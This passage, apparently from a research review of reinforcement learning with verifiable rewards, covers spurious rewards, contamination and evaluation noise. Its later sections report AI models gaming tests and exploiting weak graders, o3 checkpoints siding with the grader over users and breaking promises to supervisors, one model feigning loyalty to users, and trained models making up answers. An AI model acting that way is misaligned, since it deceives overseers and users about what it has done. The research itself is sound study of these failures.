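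They also found that some problems with no correct answer in 256 base-model attempts became solvable during ordinary training, though a larger number went from solvable to unsolved. The total number of solved problems can therefore fall even when the model learns to solve some new ones. But some problems would switch from unsolved to solved by chance. If a problem's success rate hasn't changed and there is one correct answer across 256 attempts before training and 256 after, the probability that it comes after training is 50%. The probability that all the correct answers come after training is 3% if there are 5 and 0.7% if there are 7, so only the larger jumps are evidence of learning.

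Their own method gives the most weight to problems the model fails in all eight attempts and no weight to those it solves four or more times. The resulting model's pass@256 roughly matched the base model's on three tests and beat it on the 2025 AIME, 63.3% to 53.3%, where ordinary GRPO scored 46.7%. The lead over the base model amounts to three problems in a single training run.

### New combinations of old skills

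Mathematics benchmarks make it hard to know what a base model has already learned. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using four invented systems of symbolic arithmetic. In one of them, a state is three letters, and two states combine by adding the letters' positions in the alphabet, counting A as 0 and starting again at A after Z. Combining A, C, Z with B, B, C gives B, D, B.

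Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 3 to 12 billion parameters were trained on 12,800 problems that each needed a single operation, then tested on problems that needed two to five operations in a row.

The trained model solved, at least one time in eight, 22.6% of the test problems that a base model had failed in all 128 attempts. Its average success rate on those problems was 60%. The models had received no reward for solving a multi-step problem, so the improvement must have carried over from the single steps.

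The explanation is that the probabilities of getting each step right multiply. If a problem has five steps and the model gets each right 30% of the time, independently of the others, it solves the whole problem with probability 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.24%. If training raises the accuracy of each step to 70%, that probability rises to 0.7⁵ ≈ 17%. Slightly more than doubling the accuracy of each step therefore makes a complete solution about 70 times more likely. In the trained models, the product of the step accuracies correlated well with success on the whole problem (0.69 to 0.96).

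Wang and colleagues call this a new capability, but by their own calculation, 128 failed attempts only show that the success rate is below about 2.3%. A model that succeeds 0.24% of the time would have a 27% chance of getting at least one right answer in 128 attempts. The model may therefore have been able to solve some of these problems, though rarely, before training. The experiment does show that reinforcement on easy problems can bring hard ones within reach, which an argument that treats each problem separately would miss. This qualifies the account by Chen and colleagues, because practice on a problem the model already solves can raise pass@256 on another problem, even when it has no room to rise on the first.

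Some single-step skills got worse at the same time. Llama and Gemma models improved most on operations where they had been weak and lost accuracy on those they had already mastered. Qwen models lost less. Training maximizes the average reward, so gains on many operations can outweigh losses on a few.

*Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) found a similar pattern in a model that navigates mazes from images. The base model could handle about two steps, and it solved none of the mazes with at least five steps and two turns in up to 512 attempts. After reinforcement learning, the model could handle about six steps and solved roughly 10% of two-turn mazes. Since 512 failures put the original rate below about 0.6%, this is at least a 17-fold increase if the mazes were comparable. The trained model still performed poorly on mazes with eight or more steps and four or more turns.

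### Help with problems the model cannot solve

A few worked examples may help a model learn to solve a hard problem when no easier problem leads to it. Cai and colleagues built a three-round curriculum for five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In each round, they first sampled 256 answers per training problem to find problems the model rarely or never solved. They then picked 20 to 43 of these problems and finetuned the model on a teacher's solutions to them. Finally, they ran GRPO on problems chosen to include some the model could already solve.

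The teacher's solutions only have to make a correct rollout turn up now and then. Once that happens, GRPO can take over.

The researchers tested the models on the 2024 and 2025 AIME and on MATH500:

| Over all five models | Problems |
|---|---|
| Unsolved by the base models in 256 attempts | 538 |
| Of these, solved after the curriculum | 226 |
| Previously solved, now unsolved | 38 |
| Unsolved after the curriculum | 350 |

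The curriculum raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by half a point. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 90 of its 170 previously unsolved problems, but Qwen2.5-7B solved only 15 of 50. Qwen3-8B did better on most tests with ordinary RLVR than with the curriculum.

Cai and colleagues credit the combination of the teacher's solutions and reinforcement. Their comparison includes no model given only the teacher's solutions, so how much each contributed is unknown. The teacher supplied few solutions, at most about a hundred per model, but these may contain exactly the methods the models lacked.

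Some of the starting scores also look too low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a model built for long mathematical reasoning, scored 0% on the 2024 AIME with one attempt and 16.7% with 256. The evaluation may have cut off long responses, or the checker may have missed answers because of their format. If so, the base model could have been able to solve some of the 226 problems but failed to finish or present its answers correctly.

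### Open problems solved in 2026

AI systems solved open problems in mathematics in 2026, including famous ones. Nobody had written those solutions down for a model to copy, so a reader might take this as proof that training creates new abilities.

But a proof that is new to mathematicians may still be one the base model could have produced. Many proofs combine known techniques in an order that nobody had tried, and a base model that has learned the techniques may give the right combination a small probability. Reinforcement learning could have made that combination thousands of times more likely, or it could have improved the model at each step until it could complete the whole proof. Larger base models, longer searches or better tools may also have contributed to the finished systems' success.

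To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give the base models the same problems, with the same tools and a comparable number of attempts. Outsiders don't have access to those models. Even if they did, ten thousand failed attempts at a problem would only put the base model's success rate below about 0.03%, and it might still solve the problem once in a million attempts.

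## Why scores can rise without better reasoning

Much of the evidence on what RLVR teaches comes from benchmark scores, and these can rise even when the reward has nothing to do with the answer. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, changing only the rule that decided which rollouts earned a 1. The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems:

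| Reward | What earned a 1 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Matching the known solution | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Matching the untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Wrong answer | Matching a common answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Format | Putting anything in the answer box | 13.8 |

Shao and colleagues suggest two reasons why rewarding wrong answers could help. Many of these answers were close to the right ones, so the reasoning behind them may have been mostly sound. The model also had to state a readable answer to get any reward.

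The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models also gained from most of these rewards. Llama and OLMo models usually stayed about the same or got worse when the reward was random or wrong. Many papers had tested new reward methods mainly on Qwen models. When Shao and colleagues tried two of these methods on other model families, the gains mostly disappeared.

### A habit of writing Python

Part of the difference between families comes from what the models did before training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 responses, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output. It was right 61% of the time when it used code and 28% when it didn't. Training with random rewards raised the share of responses with code to about 96%. Averaged over the different rewards, 58% of the model's improvement came from questions on which it switched from words to code.

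To test whether code caused the improvement, the researchers made untrained models begin every response with "Let's solve this using Python." Accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while it fell from 36.8% to 15.2% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It also fell for Qwen2.5-7B, which already wrote code in 92% of its responses but was more accurate without it. Nearly all of that model's gain from training came from no longer writing code.

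Writing code is only one of the behaviors involved. When the researchers withheld the reward from any response containing Python, the format reward stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the wrong-answer reward worked just as well as before on MATH-500. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that Llama also gained from spurious rewards on two kinds of task, although it almost never wrote code.

With correct rewards, by contrast, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's use of code first rose and then fell as its reasoning in words became more accurate, so the similar totals in the table came from different changes in the model.

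### How a coin flip could favor old habits

With a coin-flip reward, every rollout is as likely to get a positive advantage as a negative one, so the updates should cancel out on average. Shao and colleagues argue that clipping prevents this. A token that is already very likely can never reach clipping's upper limit, so clipping can block decreases in its probability but not increases. Wu, Zhang and colleagues explain in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) that over many updates this would make the model even more likely to write what it already tends to write.

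Experimental results are mixed on whether clipping explains the gains. In the original tests by Shao and colleagues, random rewards gave no reliable improvement without clipping, although some runs improved by chance. In similar runs, *Exploration vs Exploitation* found that scores often improved without clipping and could decline with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and the paper calculates that the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times as large as clipping's contribution. That comparison does not settle the question, because under random rewards the ordinary updates average out to zero, while clipping keeps favoring the same tokens. The gains without clipping are stronger evidence that something else can also raise scores. The February 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards* still offers clipping as the explanation.

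*Exploration vs Exploitation* proposes instead that strong models gain because they write fewer wrong responses that could be rewarded by accident. But the paper's formula doesn't explain an improvement. If six of eight rollouts are correct, proper rewards put each correct one 0.25 above the group mean, for a total push of 1.5 toward correct answers. According to the formula, random rewards remove an average of 6 × 2/8 = 1.5 from that push, leaving none. The same is true for any number of correct rollouts. The formula can help explain why strong models fluctuate less during training.

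### Gains in format

A model can also score higher by presenting its answers differently. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models did much worse when questions were put in the official chat template, the standard format for conversations. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from training only returned it to the level it had already reached without the template.

Changing the prompt can raise scores nearly as much as training does. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post to the random-reward experiments, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that putting one worked example in the prompt was enough to raise the same model's score from 51.0% to 75.4%. Reinforcement learning on a single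 example raised it further, so format doesn't explain the whole gain from training.

The program that extracts answers from responses can also inflate a gain. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) compared four reinforcement-trained models of about 7 billion parameters with their base models on general multiple-choice tests. With extractors from public code, the average gain was 22.5 points. Many of these extractors searched for a boxed answer, a format the trained models used much more often. With an extractor that also accepted answers stated in the text, the gain was 4.0 points. By this measure, format accounted for 82% of the reported gain. The estimate was 77% when independent language models were used to read the responses.

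These figures apply to Lyu's combination of prompts, extractors and tests, not to the developers' published scores. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, where both versions boxed nearly every answer, format barely affected the scores from extractors that read only the box. In a 32-billion-parameter model trained with a different recipe, almost none of the gain came from format.

### Leaked test questions

A third explanation is contamination, meaning that the model saw the test questions in its original training text. Wu and colleagues tested for this by showing models the first 60% of each problem and checking whether they could write the rest word for word:

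| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| Minerva | 0.4% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 53.6% of MATH-500 problems without seeing the whole question, but only 2% of problems on the newer LiveMathBench. Tu and colleagues ran a similar test with 80% of each problem visible and found the same pattern in larger Qwen models. They also tested factual questions from SimpleQA, on which Qwen had no consistent advantage over Llama. Qwen's success on MATH-500 is therefore unlikely to come from a general ability to complete questions. However, the test can miss leaked problems, because a model may remember a problem without being able to reproduce it.

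Contamination can raise a score during finetuning only if training makes the model recall the contaminated text more often, since the base model has already seen it. To test whether random rewards help when there is nothing to recall, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with five or ten steps. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, random rewards gave at most small and unstable gains, and rewarding only wrong answers made the model collapse.

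This supports the contamination explanation, but the comparison has two weaknesses. Long decimal calculations are a different kind of task from the problems in MATH-500, so habits that help on one may not help on the other. The researchers also replaced the binary reward with a graded one that gave credit for close answers, because exact answers were too rare.

### Tracing recall to particular layers

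Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, studied how Qwen2.5-Math-7B recalls stored answers. They found that training that rewarded wrong answers made the answers to MATH-500 problems more predictable to the model, but made the full text of the problems and answers less predictable. In Llama, both became less predictable. They also copied internal activity from the trained model into the base model, one layer at a time. From these and other tests, they concluded that layers 18–20 trigger the recall of a stored answer and later layers adapt to that signal.

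To check this, Yan and colleagues restored the original weights in parts of the trained model and tested it on questions they classed as leaked. On MATH-500, restoring layers 18–20 lowered accuracy from 98% to 86%, and restoring layers 21–22 lowered it to 92%. The trigger is therefore only part of the explanation. The classification is also doubtful. They counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterward, but better reasoning or chance could produce the same change. Minerva was also one of their two main contaminated benchmarks, yet when Wu and colleagues tested Qwen, it could complete almost none of Minerva's problems.

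A more selective test used a probe to detect likely recall from activity in layer 19, then weakened 50 neurons there whenever the probe fired. The model now got 19 of the 128 MATH-500 questions it had learned to answer correctly wrong (about 15%). This is good evidence that some of the gain depended on this mechanism, but it leaves the other 109 unexplained. The probe never fired on AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench, so scores there stayed the same.

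### Random rewards on new problems

Later work found that random rewards can raise scores even when memorized test questions are unlikely to be the cause. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used synthetic arithmetic problems and two checkpoints, or saved copies, from the original training of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2. The earlier checkpoint was saved at the end of general pretraining, and the later one after a little more training on a more selective mixture that included task-focused text.

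The earlier and later checkpoints trained on the same stored rollouts with the same random rewards, in 16 runs each. When the later checkpoint had written the rollouts, the earlier one gained 2.9 points on average and the later one gained 13.7. Rollout quality can't explain the difference because the training responses were the same, so what each checkpoint had already learned must have mattered.

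On rollouts from the earlier checkpoint, the later checkpoint rose from 13.5% to 80% in its best run, but its average gain across 16 runs was only 4.5 points. The best run accounts for about 4.2 of those points, and the other 15 gained about 0.4 points each on average, so the best result is not typical of training with random rewards.

Mao and colleagues also replaced the training questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a math problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real questions. Without the instruction, no score went above 23%. Since the training data contained no problems to solve, the model probably learned to respond to the instruction more usefully.

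*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, describes the cause as unresolved because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. The explanations are also compatible, since random updates can strengthen a useful habit, a readable format or a memorized answer, depending on which of these the model already has.

### Rerunning the evaluations

Even with correct rewards, a reported gain depends on how researchers test the base and trained models. Giving the trained model more attempts can create a gain by itself, because pass@k rises with the number of attempts. A badly chosen prompt for the base model has a similar effect because it lowers the baseline score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the baseline scores in several reinforcement learning papers with official or standardized results and argue that some underestimated their base models.

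Tu and colleagues retested published models with a common verifier, matched settings and the average of 32 single attempts per question. These are some of their results on AIME 2024:

| Model | Reported | Retested |
|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3-1.5B | 46.7% | 30.9% |
| STILL-3-1.5B | 39.3% | 31.5% |
| Polaris-7B | 72.6% | 66.5% |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 78.6% | 77.3% |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 50.0% | 51.6% |

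Across all 14 comparisons, the reported score was higher in eight and lower in six, with an average difference of 2.2 points. On AIME 2024, it was higher in six of seven. According to the abstract, several widely cited gains shrink or disappear under matched conditions. The table alone can't establish this because it contains no retested base models. It does show that scores can change by several points, and in one case by almost 16, without any change to the model.

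### Noise on a 30-question test

AIME has only 30 questions when both of the year's papers are combined, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. If a model has a probability p of answering each of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score, or its typical error from chance, is:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a score of 50% on a test of 30 questions, the standard error is 9.1 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about twice that far in each direction, so the score is compatible with a true rate from 32% to 68%.

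Some of this uncertainty comes from sampling the answers and some from the choice of questions. Suppose a model always solves ten of the 30 questions, never solves another ten, and solves the other ten half the time. Only the last ten vary between runs, so the standard error from sampling is √(10 × 0.25)/30, or 5.3 points. Two equally good models of this kind, tested once each, would still differ by 10 points or more about a quarter of the time. Averaging 32 attempts per question reduces the sampling error to 0.9 points. The error from the choice of questions stays at about 7.5 points, though some of it cancels when both models take the same test.

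Measured variation is of a similar size. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models 20 times each and found that scores on AIME 2024 varied by up to 15 points depending on the random seed, which determines the sampling. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B scored 43.8%, 47.5% and 42.9% on the same test with three seeds, even though each score averaged eight attempts per question. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) warns that even two sets of five runs can look different.

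A 3-point difference between two single runs could be noise, but R1-Zero's rise from 15.6% to 77.9% is far too large to be. Repeated tests of one finished model can't show how much the result would vary if developers trained it again. The runs by Mao and colleagues suggest that this variation can be very large, at least with random rewards.

### A minimum standard for reporting

Tu and colleagues propose three requirements for presenting a gain as better reasoning. Researchers should give the base and trained models the same number of attempts and the same settings, and report results for a range of attempts and at least three seeds. They should also report how often each model declines to answer, its accuracy on questions that both models attempted, and its calibration. If a language model grades the answers, they should check whether its scores change with the wording of its instructions.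 Finally, they should screen the benchmark for contamination and include at least one clean test.

Following the standard would reveal most of the problems described above, but it doesn't require a control run with random rewards, which Shao and colleagues recommend. Such a run would help show how much of a model's improvement comes from learning from correct answers and how much would come from almost any training.

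### Gains that remain

Correct rewards have a clearer advantage on problems published after the models' training. Shao and colleagues found that correct rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2025 more than any other reward. The other rewards changed its score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, which is equivalent to slightly more than one question at most. In the arithmetic experiment by Wu and colleagues, correct rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score above its best-of-16 score before finetuning, but they did not do the same for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

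Finished reasoning models also do well on new problems. *MathArena* (2025) tested more than 50 models on 162 problems from seven competitions held in 2025. It confirmed that contamination had affected older benchmarks but found substantial progress. AIME 2026 is a stricter test for models released in 2025, because they can't have memorized its problems. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation*, OLMo-3-7B-Think averaged 71% on the 2026 problems, about the same as its 70% on those from 2024, while Qwen3-1.7B scored 35%, down from 45%. However, developers also used supervised finetuning to build these models, so the scores don't show how much reinforcement learning contributed.

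## When passing the check differs from doing the task

A verifier can accept wrong answers or reject right ones. Suppose a developer asks for a program that adds up the primes below any number n, but tests it only with n = 20. A program that always returns 77, the correct total for n = 20, passes. A loose checker that searches the whole response for "77" will also accept one that offers 58, 77 and 78 as possible totals. Strict checkers reject right answers in an unexpected form, such as "seventy-seven" or a total outside the answer box.

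Random mistakes weaken the training signal but rarely reverse it. If the verifier accepts a share a of wrong answers and rejects a share b of right ones, a right answer earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a:

difference in average reward = 1 − a − b

If the check's two error rates are a = 10% and b = 20%, right answers receive on average 0.7 more reward than wrong ones, compared with 1 more under a perfect check, so training still favors right answers. A coin-flip reward has a = b = 50%, so the difference is zero.

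Wrongly accepted answers do the most harm on hard questions. Suppose the verifier accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. If the model answers a question correctly half the time, about 5% of the accepted responses are wrong. If it answers correctly 1% of the time, 83% of them are wrong. GRPO makes this worse, because a wrong answer that is the only one accepted in a group of eight gets an advantage of +2.65.

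A checker's consistent mistakes are more dangerous than random ones because a model can learn to adapt its output to them. If a checker always rejects numbers written as words, the model learns to write digits, which does little harm. If it always accepts a certain kind of bad program, the model may learn to write such programs. This is test-gaming, a form of reward hacking in which a model passes the tests without solving the task.

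### How a rare exploit takes over

Suppose a model genuinely attempts a programming task 99% of the time, and 20% of these attempts pass. The other 1% of the time, it exploits a weak test and always passes. The average reward is 0.208, so an exploit receives 0.792 more than the average, while genuine attempts receive 0.008 less on average.

The table below applies the simple update rule from the entropy example with a step size of 10, and assumes that the genuine attempts never improve:

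| Updates | Responses using the exploit | Average reward | Tasks really solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.21 | 20% |
| 5 | 3% | 0.23 | 19% |
| 7 | 11% | 0.29 | 18% |
| 8 | 36% | 0.49 | 13% |
| 9 | 96% | 0.97 | 1% |

A developer who watched only the reward would see a slow start followed by a breakthrough, just as the model stopped solving tasks.

The exploit spreads slowly at first because it is rare. How fast it spreads also depends on how often the model passes without it. If genuine attempts passed 90% of the time, training would at first reinforce the exploit only an eighth as strongly. On tasks the model can't solve at all, only the exploit earns a reward.

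*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a similar rule to predict how reinforcement learning will change a model's behavior. In its formula, a behavior's weight, measured on a logarithmic scale, grows with each batch by

constant × share of rollouts showing the behavior × their average advantage

Beam compared predicted and actual reward gains across 318 post-training runs. A behavior's frequency after supervised finetuning helped predict its later course, but predictions were more accurate when they also included the behavior's advantage under the reward. A safety check that finds an exploit in only 1% of responses before reinforcement learning therefore may not show how common the exploit will become.

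### How often models target their graders

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examined checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that trained only for capabilities, with no safety training. On tests designed to reveal attention to grading, two checkpoints wrote about the grader in 30–32% of responses and took a final action aimed at it in 39–42%. At least some of the responses with actions aimed at the grader therefore never mentioned it.

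In one case, a user asked for an odd number, but accompanying data showed that the grader rewarded even ones, and the model disregarded the user. On some of these tests, the checkpoints also looked for or opened the grading program in up to a third of attempts. All of these rates come from situations that make grading unusually prominent, so they are weak evidence of how often a model would do this in everyday programming.

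Models also game tests after training. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026 before its release. According to Højmark and colleagues, METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. For example, the model used intermediate submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests. The higher rate could mean that the model games tests more often, but it could also reflect a change in how well evaluators detect gaming.

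Awareness of grading is weaker evidence than gaming that a model is passing the check without doing the task. Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 during reinforcement learning and found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the response mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, its researchers could use internal activity to tell environments that were easier to exploit from harder ones. Suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behavior and lowered its training reward, which is better evidence than the activity alone that the representation mattered.

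### Separating the grader from the user

A model can learn to pass tests without any concept of a grader. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin that, during training, was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to that end whether or not the coin was there.

Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards. When the grader rewards exactly what users want, a reward-seeking model and a helpful one behave the same way. To tell them apart, the researchers had to make what the grader rewards conflict with what users want.

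In one experiment, researchers generated articles, memos and training manuals about a fictional world in which graders prefer one coding style and users prefer the opposite. They finetuned one copy of a checkpoint on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences reversed. About 4,600 documents covered each party's preference. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the model had no example to imitate. Neither style was more correct than the other, as with single and double quotation marks.

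The measure compares how often the two copies choose a given style:

gap = ln(odds if the grader prefers it) − ln(odds if the other party prefers it)

The odds are p/(1 − p), where p is the share of responses that use the style. A positive gap means the model follows the grader more than the other party.

In earlier trials, the documents described only one party's preference, and models often inferred that other parties shared it. The researchers solved this by setting two parties' preferences against each other. To check the method, they trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one each to please graders, users and OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for all three.

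### Later checkpoints followed the grader more

Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favor tended to grow during the o3 run, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or European Union law. Gaps between parties other than the grader changed comparatively little.

Another test forced a choice between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a programming task. This time the documents set the grader against OpenAI's leadership, with one favoring honesty and the other task completion. The last column follows from the published rates:

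| Checkpoint | Promises broken if the grader rewards completion | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The documents in which the grader rewarded honesty greatly changed how often the late checkpoint broke its promise, while those in which it rewarded completion had little effect. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents pushed the rate well below its starting level. The researchers suspect that reading so much about honesty itself affected the rate, so the difference between the two copies is more trustworthy than either rate alone.

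This is strong evidence that information about the grader affected the late checkpoint's choices, because the two copies differed only in which preferences their documents assigned to whom. It is weaker evidence about why the effect grew, since a later checkpoint might act more strongly on anything it learns from documents. The small changes in the other comparisons are evidence against that explanation, but they aren't decisive, because two equally strong influences would cancel out. The researchers also can't rule out that something in the documents favored the grader for unrelated reasons.

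The method can also underestimate reward-seeking. Some models recognized the conflict as a test. One gave an answer that looked loyal to users, but it wrote that it should side with them because graders would reward that.

### A failed replication and other motives

In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect. This is evidence that RLVR does not always increase reward-seeking, though one null result on a different model does not overturn the o3 finding. Olmo's training differed from o3's in too many ways to tell which difference mattered.

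Researchers also disagree about what the o3 checkpoints had learned. A model might pursue reward for its own sake, or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to its weights. The definition used by Højmark and colleagues covers both. In a discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, one researcher recalls that a common first reaction to o3's reasoning was to call it a simple reward-seeker and therefore worry less, but concludes that "we can't tell what it is".

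Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that other motives similar to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks. Any motive that leads to high reward will do well in training, so we can't tell from a high score which one a model has. The document experiment narrows the possibilities by showing that the grader's supposed preferences affect the model's behavior, but several of these motives would produce the same effect.

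### Why varied training may favor reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that quantifies the pressures making a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. A trait is any tendency whose frequency researchers can track, such as reasoning about the grader. Developers can use the framework to look for the cause of an unwanted trait instead of only suppressing it afterwards. It predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

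A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose there is enough computation for 100 updates. Each update adds 0.1 to the log-odds of a trick that works in only one environment, and 0.02 to the log-odds of a general strategy in every environment:

| Environments | Updates in each | Gain for each local trick | Gain for the general strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 2 |
| 5 | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.5 | 2 |

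When a model trains in one environment, a local trick that works only there gains five times as much as the general strategy. With 20 environments, the general strategy gains four times as much as any one local trick, although each update still strengthens it less than the trick for that environment.

An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, works out a version in which a model also gets better at each strategy with practice. In a single environment, reward-seeking can take over if it starts out more effective or if the model improves at it much faster. With many environments, what the model learns in one partly carries over to others, more so when they are similar. In simulations, reward-seeking increased with the variety of environments, provided it was more effective on average and carried over at least as well as ordinary skills. The rarer reward-seeking was at the start, the more variety it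 needed to take over.

The post calls some of its own assumptions unrealistic, including that every rollout is either reward-seeking or not, and that getting better at doing a task directly does not improve reward-seeking attempts at it. Readers also objected that varied training should favor many general skills unrelated to graders, such as arithmetic, because they too work across many environments. Reasoning about the grader may also take effort that the model could use on the task itself, and training may not favor such reasoning if it adds little to what the model can already do.

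When a model learns the wrong lesson, as the coin-collecting agent did, developers usually add environments where the learned behavior fails to earn full reward. Moving the coin, for example, would expose an agent that always runs to the right. But a reward-seeking model that predicts its grader correctly gets full reward in the new environments too, so training on them doesn't correct its reward-seeking.

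### Whether gaming spreads to other behavior

Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests. Its behavior shifted an average of 86 percentage points toward the grader's supposed preferences, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Learning to cheat apparently made the model more responsive to graders in general.

Højmark and colleagues also cite work, including MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in which training on overt reward hacking increased misaligned behavior on prompts unlike those in training. They attribute this to the model coming to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task. Because the hacking in these experiments was overt, they are better evidence of what can happen once hacking becomes common than of how often ordinary RLVR reaches that point.

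One countermeasure, inoculation prompting, changes the instructions instead of the reward. During training, the prompt says that the exploit is acceptable, so the model no longer earns rewards for going against its instructions. This reduces unwanted generalization but does not eliminate it. Training directly against bad behavior can also fall short, because a reward-seeking model may learn only what graders reward in the training situations. Schoen and colleagues (2025) found preliminary evidence of this when their alignment training carried over to new situations significantly less well if the model was more aware of its graders.

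Good behavior can also generalize. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, replicated an OpenAI experiment that rewarded traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios. They trained GPT-OSS-20B with GRPO for 100 steps, using 32 prompts per step and 16 rollouts per prompt. The model improved in subject areas left out of training and on separate alignment tests, and it better resisted prompts that pushed it to adopt a harmful persona. The results were much weaker on other models, which they attribute mainly to the quality of their synthetic data and to newer models having less room to improve.

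## Why trained models answer questions that have no answer

Plain RLVR never rewards "I don't know", so a model may learn to answer even when a question omits a necessary fact, rests on a false assumption or has no known answer.

*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) measured this with mathematics problems. The "tax" is the drop in a model's refusals during reinforcement finetuning, when it starts to make up information missing from the question.

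### Turning solvable problems into unsolvable ones

The researchers started from DeepScaleR, a collection of 40,307 mostly competition problems, and had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite them. They gave it examples of five kinds of change:

| Change | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a key fact | Suzanne's parents pledge money for each kilometer of a 5-kilometer race | The race has no stated length |
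| Make a fact vague | Nadine has 20 white pebbles and half as many red ones | Nadine has more than 20 white pebbles |
| Add an impossible condition | A machine makes 30 cans every 30 minutes | A machine makes 30 cans every 0 minutes |
| Ask about something absent | How many marbles does Alex have? | How many marbles does Johnson, who isn't in the problem, have? |
| Delete the question | How old is Jennifer's sister now? | How? |

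o3-mini could pick the kind of change, or decline if none was plausible. The result is a dataset called SUM, for Synthetic Unanswerable Math.

Some rewritten problems are hard to recognize as unanswerable. In one original problem, somebody writes the whole numbers from 1 up to some limit on a blackboard and erases one, and the rest average 35 7/17. The list must run to 69, and the erased number is 7. The rewritten version doesn't say that the list starts at 1, so the numbers from 27 to 44 with 37 erased also fit, and the question has no single answer. A model with ordinary reinforcement training assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

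Two of the researchers checked 300 random samples and judged 86.93% of o3-mini's rewrites to be correctly unanswerable, so about 13% were not. That figure is uncertain because the reviewers' final agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 0.519, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). These errors mainly affect training, since people verified all 246 problems in the SUM test set. If SUM makes up 10% of the training data, roughly 1.3% of the data may reward "I don't know" for the wrong reason.

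### Refusals before and after training

Shi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 200 steps of PPO. Every question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. They counted a response as a refusal only if the answer box contained exactly those words, so a model that explained the problem in its own words could count as failing.

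Besides SUM, the tests included 600 unanswerable word problems from UMWP and 1,032 unanswerable factual questions from SelfAware, such as where all aliens are located. Refusal rates fell for every model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the UMWP problems before training and 8% after. Eight of the twelve combinations of model and test ended with refusal rates of 1% or lower.

The drop in refusals of more than 80% reported in the abstract is relative. Before any reinforcement learning, the models refused only 0–20% of unanswerable questions on average, so training removed most of an already low refusal rate.

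### The repair and its cost

The researchers then replaced 10% of the training questions with SUM problems and gave a reward of 1 for "I don't know" on those. The table compares ordinary training with the 10% mixture, in percent:

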